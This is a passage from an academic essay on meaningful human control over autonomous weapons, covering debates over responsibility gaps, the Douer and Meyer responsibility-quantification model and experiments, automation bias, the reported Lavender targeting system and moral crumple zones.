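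For weapons, the argument would be that people asked for control because they thought nobody could be responsible without it, but responsibility actually requires tracking and tracing. This avoids the stalemate about topics. It also means that proponents have to reject Sparrow's assumption that responsibility requires control, instead of accepting it and redefining "control". They would have to show that it is fair to blame people who had no control in the ordinary sense, which was the original dispute with Sparrow.

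But they could then no longer rely on the support that the word "control" already has. If meaningful human control is a new concept, a government that has promised human control over its weapons, as the British government did in 2013, does not keep its promise merely by satisfying tracking and tracing. Mamin (2025), in *Sameness of Subject Matter in Conceptual Amelioration*, holds that some conceptual revisions require strict sameness of subject matter. Promises seem to be a good example, because a person cannot fulfil a promise by improving the definition of its words.

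Veluwenkamp and van den Hoven themselves warn against a mistake of this kind. Combining familiar words, as in "digital trust", may look like applying an established conception in a new context, but the combination has no established meaning and someone still has to construct one. They do not give "meaningful human control" as an example, but it also combines familiar words.

### Control in general and control for a purpose

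Van de Poel's distinction between generic and specific concepts offers a compromise. Generic concepts, such as control, freedom and death, are used in many practices and for many purposes. A specific concept has a limited function in a particular practice, and experts have often designed it for that function. Control engineers, for example, distinguish open-loop control, in which someone sets a system's inputs, from closed-loop control, in which the system's results also affect its inputs, as with a thermostat. Political theorists have a concept of democratic control. Van de Poel counts meaningful human control as a specific concept too.

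The main difference from the earlier reply is that specific concepts can exist side by side. Two conceptions of justice are rival answers to the same question, so whoever accepts one has to reject the other, but nobody has to choose between democratic control and closed-loop control. An army could likewise require both meaningful human control and operational control, or require only one and say which. The board investigating the radar case could report that nobody could stop the munition in version A, and then separately examine whether tracking and tracing were satisfied.

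Van de Poel's model for this is brain death. Mechanical ventilators could keep a patient's heart beating after all brain activity had stopped, and doctors did not know whether to treat such patients as dead. A Harvard committee introduced brain death as a concept for deciding how to treat them and when surgeons could remove their organs. Van de Poel thinks the concept succeeded because the committee did not try to redefine death in general. Generic concepts are much harder to redesign, because they have no single function to design for and are closely connected with many other concepts. It is also unclear who would have the authority to change them.

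By that standard, philosophers can design a notion of control for responsibility in autonomous systems, but they cannot expect everyone else to change what they mean by "control". This is probably the most accurate description of the Delft philosophers' work. Van de Poel does not think changing the subject would invalidate such work, as long as the new concept serves its function.

But even with the compromise, the proponents still have to argue that their concept of control is the one that matters for responsibility. Sparrow argues that responsibility requires control, but if meaningful human control is only one of several specific concepts of control, its presence does not show that the kind Sparrow had in mind is also present. The function of meaningful human control may also be more complicated than the 2022 reply assumed, since van de Poel reports that Veluwenkamp now gives control over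 self-driving cars the additional function of reducing risk.

### Redesigning responsibility instead

Johannes Himmelreich and Sebastian Köhler apply conceptual engineering to responsibility itself in *Responsible AI through Conceptual Engineering* (2022), one of the case studies that van de Poel cites. They argue that the dispute about responsibility gaps is largely about concepts. In their flowchart of the choices, there is probably a gap if responsibility requires the power to intervene, but there need not be one if responsibility requires no control, or only a weak kind that people can have over autonomous systems. They think finding out what people currently mean by "responsibility" would not help, because the current meaning may not be the best one.

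Himmelreich and Köhler identify six functions of the concept of responsibility:

- keeping a moral record of a person's conduct
- determining who has to explain and justify what happened
- teaching and communicating moral norms
- establishing what people deserve
- giving people an incentive to behave well
- settling who pays compensation

They then take a conception of responsibility that produces gaps and look for one that avoids the gaps and fulfils the functions at least as well. Their example comes from Sven Nyholm, who holds people responsible for what a robot does because they set it to work, supervise it and update it. They find that supervision is a good basis for deciding who has to explain an accident, and that compensation does not require control.

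This bears on the charge because the claim about purpose uses responsibility as a fixed standard for choosing between conceptions of control. If philosophers may redesign responsibility as well, the standard is no longer fixed. They could change either concept to make the two fit, and in the worst case they would close the gap by definition alone. The relatives of someone killed by an autonomous weapon would gain nothing from that. Himmelreich and Köhler guard against this by requiring a new conception to serve the purpose of the old one, so a definition that leaves the relatives without an explanation or without compensation would count as worse.

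Their list also shows that "suitably related to attributions of responsibility" is too vague to determine which conceptions of control are on topic. If we only want to know who should pay for the radar, the register of signatures would be enough. If we want someone to explain the attack to an inquiry, it is enough that the commander launched the munition and knew how it worked. What she could have done to prevent the strike matters most when we ask whether she deserves blame or punishment. Sparrow asked this last question about the commander, and it is the hardest of the three to answer without appealing to control in the ordinary sense.

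## Whether control is for attributing responsibility, 2020 to 2025

The reply to the charge depends on the claim that control over autonomous weapons matters because of responsibility. But people also want human control for other reasons. They want somebody to stop a munition that is about to hit a hospital, whoever would be to blame, and some want a person to decide about every death in war, including the lawful ones. If control has these purposes too, a conception of control suited to attributing responsibility may leave out something people were right to ask for.

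### Three tasks for the person in control

Amoroso and Tamburrini (2021), in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, give three roles to the human who shares control with a weapon. As a "fail-safe actor", she keeps a malfunction from turning into an attack on civilians. As an "accountability attractor", she is someone a court can justly convict if the weapon breaks international law. As a "moral agency enactor", she ensures that no machine makes decisions affecting people's lives, bodies and property. They consider control meaningful only if it always fulfils all three roles.

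The argument for a fail-safe actor starts from the fact that machines can make mistakes a person would be unlikely to make. Researchers have used deliberately misleading inputs to make image-recognition systems mistake school buses for ostriches and turtles for rifles. So even if autonomous weapons performed better than soldiers on average, as the roboticist Ronald Arkin hoped they might, they could still make disastrous errors that an operator would have caught. The law of war requires armies to take all feasible precautions, and Amoroso and Tamburrini doubt that an army can do this if it removes human supervision.

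The argument also depends on the premise that supervisors correct more errors than they introduce, since overruling a weapon when it is right can cause deaths too. Whether they do is an empirical question, and the answer may differ from weapon to weapon. But the argument doesn't depend on blame, so an army that never held anybody responsible would have the same reason to want such a supervisor.

Accountability comes closest to the purpose that Veluwenkamp and colleagues had in mind. Susanne Burri thinks there is little to worry about if conscientious commanders use an autonomous weapon only where it can recognise the conditions that make killing permissible. She holds a commander who uses it elsewhere responsible for the damage. Amoroso and Tamburrini reply that commanders often cannot know which kind of place they are dealing with. Their example is the Harpy NG, an Israeli munition much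 like the one in the radar case, which can search an area for up to nine hours. In that time the enemy may move a mobile radar from empty land to beside a school. To be sure she has robust tracking control in Himmelreich's sense, a commander must be confident that the real battlefield resembles the one she has in mind in every relevant respect. The more crowded and changeable the place is, the less confident she can be.

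After an unlawful strike, she could therefore plead that she had no way of knowing. The engineers, the programmers and the people who reviewed the weapon could plead that their roles were limited, or that nobody could have tested it in every situation. Since a conviction for a war crime requires intent or knowledge, a court might have to acquit them all. The state could still pay for the damage regardless of fault. Amoroso and Tamburrini do not accept payment as a substitute for a criminal trial, because a trial also condemns the act as a wrong against the international community.

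The third task rests on an argument about dignity. Sparrow holds that we have to treat an enemy as a person even in war, and that when a machine decides to attack him, in a fundamental sense nobody decides whether he should live or die. Burri answers that a robot following its algorithms no more disrespects a soldier than a lion disrespects the animal it hunts. Amoroso and Tamburrini object that she reduces a decision about a human life to a check on whether the target is legitimate. Her comparison is also weak because people send the robot, unlike the lion, and any disrespect may be theirs.

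It is less clear how specific the human decision has to be. A gunner who shells a wood does not decide about any particular soldier in it. If dignity requires a decision about each person, most artillery violates it, but if a general decision is enough, a commander who launches a searching munition has made one too. Amoroso and Tamburrini seem to take a position in between, since they think some limited kinds of autonomous targeting are consistent with dignity. They also think a machine should not make decisions about property, though it is hard to see whose dignity suffers when a munition destroys an unoccupied radar. Leveringhaus (2022) distinguishes the dignity argument from the argument that autonomous weapons replace human agency with artificial agency, and separates both from the problem of responsibility gaps.

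### How much intervention the three tasks require

To turn the tasks into rules, Amoroso and Tamburrini adapt a scale from the roboticist Noel Sharkey:

1. A human selects the targets and starts every attack.
2. A program suggests targets and a human chooses among them.
3. A program selects targets and a human must approve them before the attack.
4. A program selects and attacks targets, and a human supervisor can override it.
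5. A program selects and attacks targets without further human involvement.

They would allow only levels 1 and 2 by default, and let states agree on exceptions for particular weapons and uses. Level 3 might be enough for planned attacks on known targets, and level 4 for systems that only defend against objects such as incoming missiles. They reject level 5 unless the area and time are so tightly limited that the human really chooses the target. Version A of the radar case is at level 5, and a search of 100 square kilometres for 40 minutes is not tightly limited. Version B is at level 4, but the munition is an offensive weapon, so the operator's veto does not make it acceptable.

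The Delft account could allow version A in an empty desert. Amoroso and Tamburrini also mention deserts, but only as places where level 3, which requires a human to approve each target, might be enough for weapons that attack people. Their main reason is prevention. They criticise the view, which they ascribe to the Dutch government, that commanders can exercise all the necessary control while planning an attack. The state owes civilians a duty of care, but after the launch nobody acting for it can influence what happens to them.

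So when control also has to prevent harm, people must again be able to intervene. The strict default rests partly on the three tasks and partly on caution, because it is uncertain how the weapons will behave. Someone with more faith in checks before launch could accept all three tasks and require less intervention. But she would have to show that the checks prevent enough wrongful strikes, and showing that we know whom to blame for those strikes would not help her case.

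### Different purposes put the human in different places

Human control also serves other purposes outside war. A prisoner whose parole depends on a computer's prediction may want to understand and challenge the prediction, and a company may keep a person in charge mainly because customers then trust its system more. These purposes call for different arrangements, as do the purposes of control over weapons.

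If an army wants fewer wrongful strikes with the radar munition, it should put people wherever trials show that they prevent the most. That might be the planning stage, when staff can look up civilian radars, rather than the last eight seconds. If the army mainly wants to know who will answer for a strike, it has more choice about where to put people, and clearly assigning responsibility in advance may be enough. If it wants to respect the dignity of the people it kills, a person may have to make the last decision, even if she is less accurate than the machine.

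The phrase "meaningful human control" does not specify which of these arrangements to choose. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, summarise an analysis of each word in the phrase. "Human" could refer to a designer, an operator, a government or the person attacked. In the radar case, the owner of the civilian radar would have some control if he could register its signal with the army beforehand. This kind of control rarely comes up in the debate, and it would not make the owner responsible for the strike.

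Liu and Xu give control and accountability as two separate reasons for wanting meaningful human control. They cite the Delft paper for the concept, but they also require mechanisms that let people step in and correct a system. They are unreliable on the phrase's history, crediting it to the Delft philosophers in one place and to Article 36 in another. But they show that readers of the Delft literature can come to expect a power to intervene, which is the misunderstanding that critics worry about.

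In the paper that founded the proponents' approach, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven wanted control to avoid unreasonable risks as well as to preserve responsibility. This makes it harder for proponents to reply that they were only ever talking about the one purpose that matters in the current context.

Another possible purpose of control is to make machines act on the right values. Sven Nyholm's 2023 chapter *Responsibility Gaps, Value Alignment, and Meaningful Human Control Over Artificial Intelligence* discusses the three topics together. They are closely related, since *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* describes meaningful human control as a matter of systems "aligned with the relevant human reasons and capacities". But a weapon can be under a person's control without acting on good values, like the munition of the callous commander who wanted to destroy every radar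 in the area. If it refused her order because some of the radars were civilian, it would behave better, but she would have less control over it.

Someone who wants control only so that weapons behave well should prefer the disobedient munition. Anyone who still objects to it must value control for another reason, perhaps because they want a person to answer for the decision. The Delft account can avoid this choice by counting the lawmakers' reasons as the relevant ones, so that the disobedient munition satisfies the tracking condition, but then "human control" no longer means that the weapon does what its user decides.

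### From responsibility gaps to control gaps

Veluwenkamp, one of the proponents behind the 2022 reply, soon began to treat control as a problem of its own. In *The Risks of Autonomous Machines* (2023), he and Frank Hindriks proposed to stop worrying about responsibility gaps and worry about control gaps instead. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, repeat the proposal and extend it to organisations such as companies. They argue that the notion of a responsibility gap is incoherent:

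1. There is a responsibility gap if an artificial agent did something for which blame is fitting, but it is impossible to blame any human being for it.
2. If blame is fitting, there is a reason to attribute it.
3. If there is a reason to do something, it must be possible to do it.
4. So if blame is fitting, it is possible to attribute it, and there cannot be a gap.

This argument works only against the responsibility gap as Veluwenkamp and Hindriks define it. Matthias and Sparrow can say that a machine did serious harm and that we cannot fairly hold anyone responsible for it, without adding that blame is nevertheless fitting. Their claim is coherent, whether or not it is true, and Veluwenkamp and Hindriks allow in a note that there are other useful conceptions of responsibility gaps.

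They also explain why people are too quick to see gaps. Sometimes a harm is an accident. In other cases the blame lies with what they call enablers, such as designers, manufacturers and regulators, much as someone who sabotages a car may be to blame for a crash he never saw. They think it is a mistake to ask how much we would blame a human who had done the same thing, as Sparrow does when he says that a human would face a war crimes charge. A machine without moral understanding is more like a young child, and it does not trouble us that nobody blames young children.

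The comparison does little to answer Sparrow, who compared autonomous weapons to child soldiers. We do not blame a child soldier, but we think something has gone badly wrong, and we look for the adults who sent him. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks would look for the equivalent people among the enablers, so they still have to settle whether those people deserve blame. Oimann's survey of the debate shows that philosophers disagree about whether responsibility gaps exist, whether they are new and whether they can be solved. *Reactive Attitudes and AI-Agents* considers how victims can make sense of what has happened to them, which they would need to do even if philosophers stopped using the term "responsibility gap".

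A machine has a control gap if its actual control falls short of the moral control it ought to have, or at least to imitate. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks use "moral control" for the ability to recognise moral reasons and act on them, which Fischer and Ravizza call guidance control. How much moral control a machine ought to have depends on the risk to others, and the acceptable risk may be lower for a machine than for a person. The gap can exist for years without causing an accident. Enablers have a duty to close it, and if they fail, they are directly to blame for the gap and indirectly for any accident that results.

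This reverses the order in the 2022 reply. Control now matters because a lack of it endangers people, and somebody is to blame because she left the danger in place. But danger and blame are still not fully separate, because Veluwenkamp and Hindriks say that if an accident is blameless, the risk was acceptable. They compare a drunk driver with a sober one who crashes because the sun is in her eyes. Their inference fails if a car crashes because of a brake fault that nobody could have discovered. Nobody is to blame, but the risk was far too high, and engineers would want to remove the fault from every other car of that model. An army looking for dangerous weapons therefore has to estimate the risk without asking who would be to blame.

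Veluwenkamp and Hindriks list several ways to close a control gap. Enablers can try to turn the machine into a moral agent, or they can give its operators meaningful human control. They can also add safety barriers or restrict where the machine operates, which reduces the risk and so the amount of control the machine needs. For the radar munition, this could mean a hard limit on the search area. Meaningful human control is thus only one of several options, and Veluwenkamp and Hindriks note that they adopt it to address control gaps, although others proposed it to address responsibility gaps.

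Veluwenkamp and Hindriks also describe meaningful human control differently. They write that operators who can interact suitably with a semi-autonomous machine "will be able to intervene and prevent accidents and other mistakes". In the 2022 reply, an agent could have meaningful human control without being able to influence the system causally. The two accounts only partly conflict, since Veluwenkamp and Hindriks are discussing machines that still have operators, and they keep the ideas of tracking and tracing. But when the purpose is prevention, even a defender of the concept explains its value by the ability to intervene.

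*What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (Veluwenkamp, 2025) goes further and divides the concept of a responsibility gap into epistemic responsibility gaps, where it is hard to find out who is to blame, and control misalignments, where control is not distributed as it ought to be. The board investigating the radar case faces an epistemic gap if it cannot establish who approved the search area. If the operator in version B had the veto while somebody in another building had the information he needed, control was misaligned, even if the board knows exactly who did what.

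This partly concedes the charge of changing the topic. People can now investigate a problem about control without first deciding who is to blame, and that is the problem the minister raises when she asks whether anyone could have called back the munition. The 2022 reply implied that she should be interested in something else. However, the new distinction does not show that tracking and tracing are the wrong conception of control. It leaves open why control should be distributed one way rather than another, and one good reason may be that the people who have to answer for a weapon should be able to affect what it does.

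### Blame without prevention, and prevention without blame

Suppose an army requires an officer to read and sign a report on civilian radars before each launch of the radar munition. A log records everything, and nobody can recall the munition once it is launched. One day the officer reads that an airfield will switch on its radar within the hour. She signs the report and launches anyway because she does not want to wait, and the munition destroys the radar. The arrangement did not prevent the strike, but it did identify someone who deserves the blame. Unlike the officer who merely signs a register to take the blame, she knew what would happen and made the decision herself.

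Another army gives the munition a filter that compares every signal with a library of civilian ones and breaks off the attack if it finds a match. Several companies build and update the filter, and no human takes part after launch. The filter spares the airfield's radar and many others, but eventually it lets the munition destroy one. An inquiry finds that two updates, each harmless alone, combined to cause the error, but it cannot establish who should have tested them together. The filter prevents most strikes on civilian radars but leaves the blame unclear when it fails.

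The people who work at the airfield would probably prefer the filter, and a prosecutor would prefer the signed report. An army could use both, but if it has to decide which to improve first, it needs to know what it wants control for. Under the Delft account, the officer with the signed report satisfies the tracing condition, and if her own reasons are the relevant ones, the munition tracked them. The filter responds better to the reason to spare civilians, but it fails the tracing condition if nobody at any of the companies understood the whole system. This leads to the awkward result that the arrangement that lost the radar can count as meaningful human control while the one that usually saves it does not. Proponents can avoid this by counting the law's reasons instead of the officer's, but then they are choosing the relevant reasons with prevention in mind.

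### Whether fair blame requires the means of prevention

The proponents' best answer is that a conception of control designed for responsibility also provides for prevention, because it is unfair to blame someone for a harm she had no means of preventing. On this view, an army that makes sure somebody can fairly be blamed for a wrongful strike also makes sure that somebody could have prevented it. TU Delft's *What is meaningful human control?* similarly describes control as a way to affect the outcome so that people can take responsibility and act on it.

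The answer is right about blame, but it does little to guarantee prevention. The officer with the signed report could have saved the airfield's radar by keeping the munition on the ground. That is enough to make blaming her fair, so the principle does not require that anyone be able to stop the munition later. In version A, a careful commander had every reason to think there were no civilian radars in the area, so she could not have known to do anything that would have prevented the loss. Under the principle, we should not blame her, but the army is not required to install an abort command.

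Proponents can reach that conclusion only if they also claim that somebody must be to blame for every wrongful strike. Even Sparrow does not claim this, since he accepts that some deaths in war are accidents. An abort command is easier to justify by the harm it would prevent.

Prevention also does not depend on fair blame. The filter saved radars whether or not anyone could have been blameworthy for its failures. If blame is fair only when someone had the means to prevent the harm, then prevention is more basic than blame, and control in something like the ordinary sense explains why the blame is fair. This does not refute the claim that control is for attributing responsibility, because people can want control for the sake of what it makes possible. But proponents need some idea of what it takes to prevent a harm before they can use responsibility to decide what counts as control.

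Some philosophers would not accept the principle for every kind of responsibility. A paper from HCSS (2025), a think tank in The Hague, holds that the unpredictability of self-learning weapons might seem to rule out meaningful human control but does not rule out moral responsibility. For cases in which nobody seems to be responsible for a bad outcome, *Closing the Responsibility Gap* recommends allocating responsibility mainly to people who had "prerequisite control", rather than control over the outcome itself, and who expected to benefit personally. Van de Poel and Sand, in *Responsibility beyond Control*, describe a paradox in which new technology gives people more control over their surroundings but also creates risks that they can hardly control. If people were responsible only for harms they had the means to prevent, nobody might have to answer for many of those risks. Holding people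 responsible because they expected to benefit seems fair for compensation, and perhaps for explaining what happened. It is less convincing for blame, since expecting to profit from a weapon does not make someone guilty of the harm it causes.

The principle does not answer the dignity argument either. Suppose an autonomous weapon attacks only enemy soldiers whom it may lawfully attack. There is no wrongful strike to prevent and nobody to blame, but someone who accepts the dignity argument still objects that no person decided these men should die. A proponent of the principle could reply that tracing requires someone who understands that she may have to answer for the weapon's effects, and that relatives could ask her why the men died. She could explain why she launched the weapon and what kind of soldier it was set to attack, but she might not know why it attacked these men in particular.

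## What experiments and wartime use show about control and blame, 2018 to 2026

If it is unfair to blame people for harms they could not prevent, it matters whether the people armies put in control of weapons can prevent them. An operator with a veto has operational control, but we do not yet know how often the operator's decision changes what the weapon does. Since 2018, engineers have tried to measure this, and psychologists have studied whom people blame when a person and a machine make a mistake together.

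### A measure of the human contribution

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, set out to calculate how much of a joint outcome comes from the human. They call the result causal responsibility. It is different from blame, accountability and liability, and closer to a measure of control. They suggest using it to estimate how meaningful a person's involvement is, on the premise that meaningful human control requires some causal responsibility for the outcome. Their formula is:

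Resp(Z) = H(Z | Y₁ … Yₘ, Yₐ, Yₛ) / H(Z)

Z is the action that results, such as attacking a detected object or sparing it. The Ys describe the machine: Y₁ to Yₘ are its sensor readings, Yₐ is its estimate of how likely each possible situation is, and Yₛ is the action it selects. H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. With two possible actions, it is 0 if one is certain and 1 if both are equally likely. H(Z) is the uncertainty about the action before we know any of the Ys. The numerator is the uncertainty that remains once we know all of them, which Douer and Meyer ascribe entirely to the human. The ratio is 0 if the machine's output fully determines the action, and 1 if the action does not depend on the machine.

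For a weapon that classifies objects and leaves the last word to an operator, the formula shortens to H(Z | Y) / H(Z), where Y is the machine's classification. Suppose the machine classifies 50 objects as targets and 50 as non-targets, and the operator attacks 45 of the first group and 5 of the second. He attacks half of all the objects, so H(Z) is 1 bit. Once we know the classification, there is a 90 per cent chance that he follows it, and the remaining entropy is:

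−0.9 × log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 × log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.47 bits

His causal responsibility is therefore about 47 per cent, although he followed the machine nine times out of ten. If he went against each kind of advice only one time in a hundred, it would be about 8 per cent.

His reason for departing from the advice does not affect the result. Suppose he has no information of his own and rolls a ten-sided die for each object, doing the opposite of what the machine advises whenever he rolls a one. In the long run he still follows the machine nine times out of ten, so his causal responsibility is again 47 per cent. An expert would get the same score if the machine misclassified one object in ten in each group and she corrected every error. Someone who ignored the machine and tossed a coin for each object would score 100 per cent. The measure therefore counts random deviation as a human contribution. In their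 calculations for weapons, Douer and Meyer assume a rational operator, who departs from the advice only when his own information gives him a reason to. But the problem returns when anyone applies the formula to real people's behaviour.

The measure can also give a low score to an operator who seems to be in control. If she carefully checks every object and the machine happens to make no mistakes, she always agrees with it and scores 0. A colleague who follows the machine without looking gets the same score, although she would have stopped a wrongful strike and he would not. The formula uses only how often each combination of advice and action occurs, whereas operational control and the tracking condition both concern what would happen in other circumstances. A low score is a good reason to examine what the operator could see and do, but it does not prove that she lacked control.

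Douer and Meyer applied the model to a simplified weapon that encounters only targets and objects resembling them. The operator's share depends mainly on his sensitivity, meaning how well he can tell the two apart, relative to the machine's. When the machine's sensitivity is more than double his, his share falls below 20 per cent, and when it is more than triple, his share is close to zero. His share can rise to 40 to 50 per cent if he and the machine's designers weigh the possible errors very differently, because he then has reason to distrust even a very accurate machine.

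In this model it makes no difference whether the operator is in the loop or on the loop, since he receives the same information and has the last word in both cases. This result holds only because the model leaves out time. In version B of the radar case, the operator needs nine seconds to decide but has eight. That delay would let every strike go ahead if he were on the loop, but would prevent every strike if he were in the loop.

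The formula also needs many repetitions, so it cannot help a board of inquiry investigating a single strike. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (Douer and Meyer, 2023) proposed two further scores for single events. The first estimates how much of the information behind a decision came from the person rather than the machine. The second measures how reasonable the action was, given what the person knew. The operator in version B would score 0 on information, because he knew only what the machine showed him about the radar, but letting the strike go ahead may still have been reasonable. The two scores together fit the common reluctance to blame him better than a single number would.

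The score for reasonableness, however, depends on the scale used to measure benefit. It is calculated as e^U(chosen) / e^U(best), where U is the expected benefit of an action. If the best action's expected benefit is one unit higher than the chosen action's, the score is 37 per cent. Doubling all the values lowers the score to 14 per cent, although the decision is the same. A court would need an agreed scale of benefits before it could use such a score.

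### Calculated, measured and felt contributions

Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, compared the model's predictions with the behaviour of 60 students. The students played quality inspectors deciding from the length of a rectangle whether a product was defective. A red or green square showed them an automatic classifier's result. Half of the students had an easy task, because the two kinds of product differed clearly in length, and half had a hard one. Each student completed 100 trials with an accurate classifier and 100 with a less accurate one, and afterwards rated their own contribution on a scale from 1 to 7.

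| Inspector's task and classifier | Calculated contribution | Measured contribution | Felt contribution (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard task, less accurate classifier | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
| Hard task, accurate classifier | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
| Easy task, less accurate classifier | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
| Easy task, accurate classifier | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |

The calculated values assume that people make the best possible use of the classifier. The students' contributions were close to these values except when the task was hard and the classifier was accurate. Then they trusted themselves too much and contributed almost four times as much as they should have. They would have done better by ignoring the rectangles and following the classifier. A second experiment with 30 students had the same result, and their measured contribution was 43 per cent when the calculated value was 12. More human involvement,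 as this measure defines it, can therefore mean more errors.

The classifier's quality had a large effect on the students' measured contribution. Its partial eta squared, the share of variation it explained after setting aside the other factors, was 0.69, against 0.15 for the difficulty of the task. The students' ratings followed the same pattern, so they seem to have known roughly how much they were adding. But they were rating how far they had relied on the classifier, and people can know they added little to a decision and still feel guilty about it. Also, nobody was harmed when a student accepted a defective product.

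People who watch from outside may judge responsibility less accurately. In *Judging One's Own or Another Person's Responsibility in Interactions With Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2020), one member of each pair of participants worked with an automated system while the other watched. The observers gave too little weight to the system's capabilities when they judged how responsible their partner was. A board of inquiry could make the same mistake about an officer who was right to trust a good system.

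### Deference to automated advice

The students in Tel Aviv trusted the accurate classifier too little, but most of the worry about weapons is that operators will trust machines too much, which psychologists call automation bias. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested for both tendencies in a preregistered experiment that asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those who knew a little about it were the most inclined to rely on it too much, and this levelled off among those who knew most. The participants were members of the public, so the result does not show how trained operators behave, but it suggests that a short introduction to a system could make people more likely to over-rely on it.

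Colin Holbrook and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI recommendations about whether or not to kill*, found stronger deference. Participants had to tell enemies from civilians in briefly shown images and decide whether to kill. A robot then agreed or disagreed with them at random. When it disagreed, they reversed their decision in most cases, which made their performance substantially worse. Because the robot disagreed at random, good advice cannot explain these reversals.

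Feedback may partly explain why the students in Tel Aviv behaved so differently. They learned after every trial whether they had been right, so they could judge how far to trust the classifier and their own eyes. An operator in a war may never find out whether the person he approved as a target was a fighter. If armies want operators to be able to correct a machine, they probably have to let them practise on cases with known answers.

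### The Lavender reports

The best-known wartime evidence concerns Lavender, a decision-support system that the Israeli army used in the war in Gaza. It was not an autonomous weapon, because humans approved the targets and carried out the strikes. The journalist Yuval Abraham reported on it in +972 Magazine and Local Call in April 2024, citing six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers. They said Lavender analysed surveillance data on most of Gaza's inhabitants and rated each person from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. At one point it had marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants.

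About two weeks into the war, the officers said, staff checked a random sample of several hundred names and found that Lavender was right about 90 per cent of them. The army then allowed wide use of its lists, without requiring officers to examine the underlying intelligence for each person. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, approved dozens a day and had "zero added-value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". The main check was that the target was a man, since the armed groups had no women in their ranks.

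The Israeli army denied the central claims, saying that it did not use an artificial intelligence system to identify terrorist operatives or predict whether someone was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people its forces could attack. According to the army, analysts had to examine each target independently and verify that it met the definitions in international law and the army's own directives. The two accounts disagree about what officers did as well as what to call the system, and nobody outside the army has been able to resolve the disagreement from its records.

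If the officers are right, their review could catch only one kind of error, a woman on the list. A civilian man with a suspicious pattern of phone calls would pass. An error rate of 10 per cent across 37,000 names would mean about 3,700 people wrongly marked, though the sample may not have been representative and the reports do not establish how many of them the army attacked. The officer's description of his added value roughly matches the result Douer and Meyer's measure would give for someone who almost always follows the machine.

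Lavender, as the officers describe it, would be at level 2 or level 3 on Amoroso and Tamburrini's scale. Amoroso and Tamburrini allow level 2 by default. At level 3, a human only approves the program's targets. An army could therefore keep a human in the loop for every strike and still have almost no human judgment about who the targets are.

But the case is not good evidence of a responsibility gap. The officers could have refused to approve a target after a 20-second review, although refusing may have had consequences for them. Their commanders knew the error rate, if the reports are accurate, and chose the procedure anyway. The commanders probably satisfy the tracing condition, since they understood what the system could do and could have known that others might hold them to account. An inquiry could ask them why they accepted such a high error rate and so short a review.

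### Whether such systems erode judgment

Three years before these reports, Schwarz argued in *Autonomous weapons systems, Artificial Intelligence and the problem of meaningful human control* that a person can hardly exercise moral agency while working inside a targeting system. She starts from Fischer and Ravizza's guidance control, the theory behind the Delft account, but asks whether an actual operator can meet its conditions.

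Schwarz finds three obstacles. The first is cognitive. People use quick, automatic reasoning for routine tasks, and it tends to suppress doubt and ignore missing evidence. Slower deliberation can correct it, but a fast system leaves little opportunity for that. The second is epistemic, because the operator does not know what data the system learned from or what it has left out. A subordinate may know enough about a human commander's background and prejudices to challenge a suspicious order, but she has no comparable knowledge of an opaque program. Frequent updates can also make her experience of the program's mistakes out of date. The third is time, since a system may present a target and recommend action within seconds.

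She concludes that using such systems may lead to a "de-skilling of moral faculties" in decisions about life and death. Operators would then lose the ability to make the judgments the army had kept them in the loop to make. This is a stronger claim than saying that operators defer to machines. Experiments on automation bias can show that someone follows bad advice on one occasion, but not that months of working with the system have made them worse at moral judgment. To show that, researchers would have to test the same operators before and after a long period with the system, and compare them with others who had done similar work without it.

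The Lavender reports are consistent with her argument but do not confirm it. The officers also described pressure from their superiors to produce more targets, and those superiors may have wanted the reviews to be short. Someone who approved a target after 20 seconds because of orders may still have known that the review was too short. The officers who spoke to a journalist about it had evidently kept some of their moral judgment.

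Even if Schwarz is right about operators, proponents of tracking and tracing can reply that a commander or designer with more time and knowledge may satisfy the tracing condition instead. That is a fair answer about responsibility, but it means that the operator's presence may add nothing to meaningful human control, and that an army should not count him as a safeguard.

### Operators who absorb the blame

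An operator who contributes little can still be useful to an organisation as someone to blame. Madeleine Clare Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares such people to the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. When a complex automated system fails, the nearest human may bear the moral and legal responsibility for a failure she had little power to prevent, which protects the reputation of the technology and its builders.

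One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A relief valve had stuck open, but a light on the control panel suggested that it was closed, because the light showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. The operators misread the situation and reduced the flow of cooling water. Another case is the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447 into the Atlantic, which killed 228 people. Ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors, the autopilot switched itself off, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand at high altitude, which they had rarely practised. The operators and pilots did make errors, but Elish argues that public accounts concentrated on those errors and paid too little attention to the design that had made them likely.

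The unfair share of an operator's blame is harder to determine when she was also careless. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Investigators found that the safety driver had been looking at her phone. They also found that Uber had disabled emergency braking whenever the computer was driving, and that the system did not warn the driver when it detected a need to brake. Prosecutors charged the driver but not the company, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment. She deserved some blame because she could have watched the road, but the company had made her attention the last safeguard in a job where attention easily lapses.

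*Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* provides experimental support for Elish's argument. Participants rated, from 0 to 100, how responsible a driver, her car and its manufacturer were for a crash, and whether the driver could have taken control successfully. They blamed the driver most, even though they recognised that automation had reduced her ability to avoid the crash.

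### Whom people blame for what a weapon does

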